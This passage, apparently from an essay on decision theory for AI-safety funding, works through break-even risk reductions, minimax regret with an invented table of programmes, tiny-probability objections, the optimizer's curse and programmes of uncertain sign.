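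$100 billion / $3,400 trillion ≈ 0.00003

To break even, the programme has to reduce the risk by about 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 34,000. That is 0.03% of an initial risk of 10%, 0.3% of a risk of 1%, and 29% of a risk of 0.01%. If the initial risk is below about 0.003%, even eliminating it wouldn't justify the programme's cost.

People who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 10% can still agree that the programme is worthwhile if they think it would reduce the risk at least somewhat, but the calculation can't show that it would.

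The threshold is much higher for a programme that only delays a catastrophe. If the average American has 40 years left, a one-year delay is worth a fortieth as much as a permanent reduction. The programme is worth its cost only if the catastrophe has a probability of at least 0.12%, before counting any benefits of AI that people lose by waiting. Both programmes are worth their cost to someone who puts the risk at 1%, but to someone who puts it at 0.05%, only a permanent reduction is, provided it removes at least 6% of the risk.

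Passing the test doesn't make a programme the best use of the money either. A $100 billion programme that just breaks even saves 10,000 people on average, and the government could expect to save as many by spending the same amount on ordinary safety measures at $10 million a life.

The same method works for smaller disasters, where the numbers are a little less speculative. Righetti values the extra deaths in the AI scenario, about 12,000 a year on average, at roughly $100 billion. Spending $10 billion a year would pay for itself if it prevented a tenth of them, even if human extinction were impossible. The experts in the 2025 survey thought safeguards could remove about nine-tenths of a similar increase. But these deaths could happen anywhere in the world, so a government that counted only its own citizens would need the spending to prevent a larger share of them.

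### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Economists speak of deep uncertainty when nobody can assign credible probabilities to the possibilities. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes how to choose in such cases. The first step is to discard any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse. Nearly everyone accepts this step, but it usually leaves several options, and there is no single best rule for choosing among them.

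The table shows the net benefits of four invented programmes in billions of dollars. An option's regret in a scenario is how much less it achieves than the best option in that scenario. For example, if research works, the small programme gains 100 and the full one gains 900, so the small programme's regret is 800.

| Programme | AI is not dangerous | Research works | Research backfires | Average | Largest regret |
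|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Small | −10 | 100 | −20 | 23 | 800 |
| Medium | −50 | 500 | −200 | 83 | 400 |
| Full | −100 | 900 | −500 | 100 | 500 |

The full programme has the highest expected value if the three scenarios are equally likely. But if research has a 30% chance of working and a 40% chance of backfiring, the medium programme is best. If research has a 20% chance of working and the other two scenarios have a 40% chance each, the small programme is best. An evaluator can find where the answer changes by trying many sets of probabilities, as Jones did in his 10 million simulations, but must still judge what range of probabilities to try.

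Minimax regret needs no probabilities. It selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the medium programme. Maximin selects the option with the best worst-case result, which is to have no programme. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they agree only in special cases. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, says maximin is often too conservative. In the table, it would reject any programme with any chance of a loss.

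Climate researchers already use minimax regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across 100 versions of a climate and economic model. It averages over uncertain numbers within each version but assigns no probabilities to the versions, then picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. An AI funder could do the same with several models of how research lowers risk. But those models would be much less trustworthy than climate models, which scientists can check against temperature records.

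Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody should choose can change which of the other options the rule selects. Suppose somebody proposes a crash programme that gains 2,000 if research works, loses 3,000 if it backfires and loses 300 if AI is not dangerous. The rule rejects the crash programme because its largest regret is 3,000. But its possible gain of 2,000 raises the medium programme's largest regret to 1,500 and the full programme's only to 1,100, so the rule now selects the full programme.

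A robust choice is one that does acceptably well in every plausible scenario, even if it isn't the best in any. If a government can't accept a loss of more than $50 billion, only the small programme and no programme qualify, and the small one gains something if research works. The result here depends on how large a loss is acceptable, and with a limit of $200 billion the medium programme would qualify too.

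The small programme can be much more valuable if the government can decide later whether to expand it. Suppose the programme reveals which scenario is true, and the government then expands it only if research works. Starting late might reduce the gain from 900 to 800. The average result is then 257, compared with 100 for launching the full programme immediately. Waiting is still better unless the delay cuts the gain below 330.

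This is a strong argument for spending on things that make later decisions possible, such as the tools for a slowdown that AI company employees requested in July. It fails if the dangerous system arrives before we have learned enough to make those decisions. A small programme also doesn't preserve the option to expand later if the experts it would need have all taken other jobs.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

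A problem with expected value is that a tiny probability can outweigh everything else if the stakes are large enough. Suppose somebody claims that a project has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving the 10 million billion future lives in Bostrom's calculation. The project then saves 10,000 lives on average. Almost any project could be justified this way, because nobody can prove that the chance is zero.

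One reply is that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

That only partly answers the objection, because the relevant probability is that a particular programme makes the difference. Governments routinely pay for small reductions in risk. A road safety programme that lowers each American's risk of death by 1 in 34,000 saves about 10,000 people, and statisticians can check that it did. The break-even AI programme also saves 10,000 people on average, but it almost certainly saves nobody and has a 1-in-34,000 chance of saving everyone. Someone who prefers the road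 safety programme isn't obviously making a mistake, particularly since the estimate of its effect rests on data, while the estimate for the AI programme rests on judgement.

The problem is much smaller when the calculation counts only people now alive. With $3,400 trillion at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing the loss is worth $3,400. Extremely small probabilities justify large budgets only when the calculation also includes astronomical numbers of future people, and Thorstad's objections are separate reasons to distrust those numbers.

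### The optimizer's curse

Funders usually estimate the value of many programmes and pick the one that looks best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that funders should expect the chosen programme to fall short of its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose three programmes are all worth zero, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85. With ten programmes it will average 1.54, because there are more chances for a large error. The expected shortfall is smaller when the programmes' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures in 2007, but this pattern held.

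Their remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the funder would have expected before seeing it:

corrected value = prior + w × (estimate − prior)

The weight, w, is the variance of the programmes' true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. Suppose a typical programme is worth 1. A speculative programme has an estimate of 10, but its error is typically three times as large as the real differences between programmes, so w is 0.1 and the corrected value is 1.9. A better-understood programme has an estimate of only 4, but its error is typically about as large as those differences, so w is 0.5 and the corrected value is 2.5, which ranks it above the speculative programme.

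Estimates in AI safety are very noisy. The low and middle estimates of what one researcher achieves in a year differed by a factor of about 24,000. A programme that looks a hundred times better than its rivals may therefore just have the most optimistic evaluator. Spending can still be justified after correcting for this. If an estimate of 0.3 percentage points shrinks by 90%, the remaining 0.03 points is still ten times the break-even level in the $100 billion example.

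The prior is hard to set. A medical funder can base one on how well hundreds of earlier treatments worked, but there is no such record for preventing human extinction. The correction also can't remove an error that all the estimates share. If every evaluator overestimates how much research lowers the risk, every programme will look too good.

### When even the sign is unknown

Spillovers and races could make a programme increase risk, and an evaluator may have no idea whether they outweigh its benefits. Suppose a programme will change the probability of catastrophe by d percentage points, and h is the chance that the change is a reduction. The expected reduction is:

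(2h − 1) × d

If d is 0.03, the $100 billion programme breaks even when h is about 55%. If d is only 0.003, it breaks even only if it is certain to help. When d is large, the programme can therefore be worth funding even if it is only slightly more likely to help than to harm. Someone who thinks that help and harm are equally likely, and equally large, should expect no net benefit from it.

Unknown effects cancel out when there is no reason to expect one more than the other. For example, a researcher's commute could delay another driver and so prevent an accident, or it could cause one. But people can give specific reasons why safety work might or might not speed up deployment, and these need not balance.

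When it is unclear whether safety work would raise or lower risk, funders can often choose projects whose effect is clearer, such as those with little commercial use. They can also pay for research on the question itself, such as studies of whether companies release models sooner after safety improvements. Refusing to spend doesn't avoid the uncertainty, because leaving AI development as it is also has effects that nobody can predict.
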